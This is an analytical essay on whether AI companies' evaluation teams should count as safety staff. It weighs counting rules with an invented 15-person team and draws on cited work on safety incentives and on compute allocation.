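Suppose a company's executives have already fixed the launch date, the safeguards and the next training run, and no test result could change their plans. The evaluation team still works as carefully as ever. Marketing staff quote its scores, lobbyists mention its expertise, and product managers use its findings to plan what to sell next.

The executives at that company don't recognise any safety use for evaluation. The joint work has become commercial work, and the five people who worked only on safety produce reports that change nothing. Counting any of the evaluators as a sign that the company is careful would be misleading.

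Heidy Khlaaf, who also questioned the Mythos Preview announcement, thinks Anthropic's reputation has always been better than its conduct. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, she says the company marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" and is now dropping it because it no longer suits the company's interests. She also criticizes Anthropic's safety policy for concentrating on future catastrophes and giving too little attention to harm from current models. She is criticizing the company as a whole, but an evaluation team without influence would be a good example of what she describes.

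The argument for not counting the team as safety staff is sound if the team has no influence. That is hard to establish, because a team whose results have never stopped a launch might still be able to stop one. Better evidence that it has no influence would be an internal record showing that executives had made the decision before the evaluation, or a case in which a model clearly crossed a threshold and the company did nothing. Anthropic's ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 suggest that its team did have influence.

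Even if executives ignored the team, its results could be valuable to other people. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that publishing results shows outsiders what a model can do and makes the company accountable for its response. Publishing the methods also lets others check and improve the tests. If the details are dangerous, the company can share them privately with governments, other developers and outside evaluators. Officials might then restrict a model, and software companies might fix flaws before attackers find them. Christiano expected people outside the field to learn the most.

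This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the whole team should count as safety staff. The information has to reach somebody who can act on it, with enough detail to be useful, and the company chooses what to release. An official can learn very little from a single score in a launch post. If the executives ignored every result, it would still be fair to count the people whose findings reach governments or the public in a usable form, and those who run the tests behind them. An evaluator whose results only the marketing staff use would not count.

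### What if earning money disqualified the work?

A rule that excluded all profitable work would exclude much of what people ordinarily call AI safety, probably starting with alignment training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it also makes the model follow instructions, which customers pay for.

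If evaluation teams didn't count as safety staff because their results help sell the product, people who work on filters wouldn't count either, since filters allow a company to sell a model it might otherwise hold back. The same would apply to much of the security around the weights, which are valuable property as well as dangerous if stolen. Only work with no commercial value would still count, and a safety technique would be excluded as soon as customers began to value it.

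*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when safety is profitable. In its scenario, one company provides an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies can therefore gain by training the chatbot further or by paying the provider for a safer one.

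Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the provider may spend too little, because it does not receive the full benefit of its own safety work. So the same work can be profitable, useful for safety and underfunded. Tsoy's model covers everyday accidents but not catastrophic risks. The commercial incentive to reduce catastrophic risks is probably weaker, since most of the victims would not be the company's customers.

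Ren and colleagues would still exclude some alignment work. They discuss the objection that much alignment work is really "business alignment", which fits models to people's preferences about tasks such as writing code and summarising documents. Their finding that MT-Bench scores closely follow general capabilities supports the objection. But the reason for excluding such work is that it mostly makes the model more capable, not that it earns money.

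The comparison with alignment training therefore shows that a rule based on earnings fails, but it does not prove that every evaluator should count as safety staff. Alignment training makes the model itself safer, for example by teaching it to refuse to help with a weapon, whereas an evaluation makes nothing safer until somebody acts on it. Evaluators' claim to be safety staff thus depends much more on the company's decisions than the claim of staff who do alignment training.

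### Rules for counting evaluators

A company or regulator could turn these arguments into several different rules. The table applies five of them to the invented team of 15.

| Rule | Result | Records needed | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the whole team | 15 | A staff list and a definition of an evaluation team | Move product testers into the team |
| Exclude the team | 0 | The same | Give evaluators other safety titles, such as "alignment researcher" |
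| Report evaluators on a separate line | 15, outside the main safety total | The same, with contractors listed separately | Move people between the two lines to make either one grow |
| Divide by working time | 5, 8.5 or 12, depending on the treatment of joint work | Timesheets or regular samples of tasks, and a published rule for joint work | Record commercial work as joint work |
| Count only work that can affect a decision | At most 12 | Dated results, the thresholds set beforehand, and records of who read the results and what they decided | Attach every test to a decision that has already been made, or set a threshold that no model will reach |

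Counting the whole team is easiest, but it includes the three people who work only on customer demonstrations. Excluding the whole team is a larger mistake because it leaves out the evaluators too. It also creates a bad incentive, since a company could close its evaluation team without reducing its safety headcount, and could even increase that headcount by moving the evaluators to another safety team.

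If companies reported evaluators on a separate line, readers could add them to the safety total or leave them out, without anyone first having to settle whether they are safety staff. The companies have not published such a line, so outsiders have to guess whether the existing headcounts include evaluators. A separate line would not show how much of the team's time goes to safety, however, and a company could still count product testers as evaluators.

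Dividing by working time would fix that, if the time were recorded honestly. It could also let readers check claims that they can't check now. In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. He gave no number and did not define what counts. If a company published S, M and J separately, readers could calculate all three time-based figures.

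The last rule best reflects the reason for having evaluators, but it is the hardest to apply. If two of the 12 people who do safety or joint work run tests that finish too late to affect any decision, the count falls to 10. The rule has to cover results that could have changed a decision, because counting only those that did would penalise a team for testing safe models. It should also cover decisions by governments and other outsiders, because informing them has value too.

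Someone independent would have to examine the company's private records to apply this rule. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require them. These evaluators could compare the date of a test with the date of the decision it supposedly informed, and interview the staff involved. Checking a headcount is not their main job, but they would be better placed to do it than anyone who relies on job titles.

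### Avoiding the classification

Regulators would face the same problem if they required companies to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests a minimum share of computing power, perhaps starting at 5 per cent and rising to 25. The group expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could tell them apart.

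Its preferred solution is to make companies publish, with limited exceptions, the code and results of all work done with the computing power set aside for safety. A company that used this computing power to make its models stronger would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor could mainly check whether the work had been published, instead of judging whether each project was really about safety.

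A publication requirement suits evaluators less well than many other researchers, because evaluators have to keep their most dangerous material private. Published tests can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes the tests less useful. Exceptions to the requirement would have to cover much of the most sensitive evaluation work, and auditors would again have to judge that work case by case.

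The AI Futures Project also offers an alternative in which auditors would confirm that the computing power went to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any discoveries in its best models. The required share would depend on that gain. Auditors could similarly ask how much a training team benefits from an evaluation team's graded tasks and elicitation methods.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to make that estimate. In its mathematical model, a developer divides its computing power among safety research, capability research and customers. Fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works makes the outcome only slightly worse in the cases Gan tested, unless the safety research also advances capabilities, in which case the same fixed share can have quite different consequences. The results depend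 on assumed levels of risk, but they suggest that a regulator who sets a minimum for safety should worry less about whether the work earns money than about whether it speeds up the next model.
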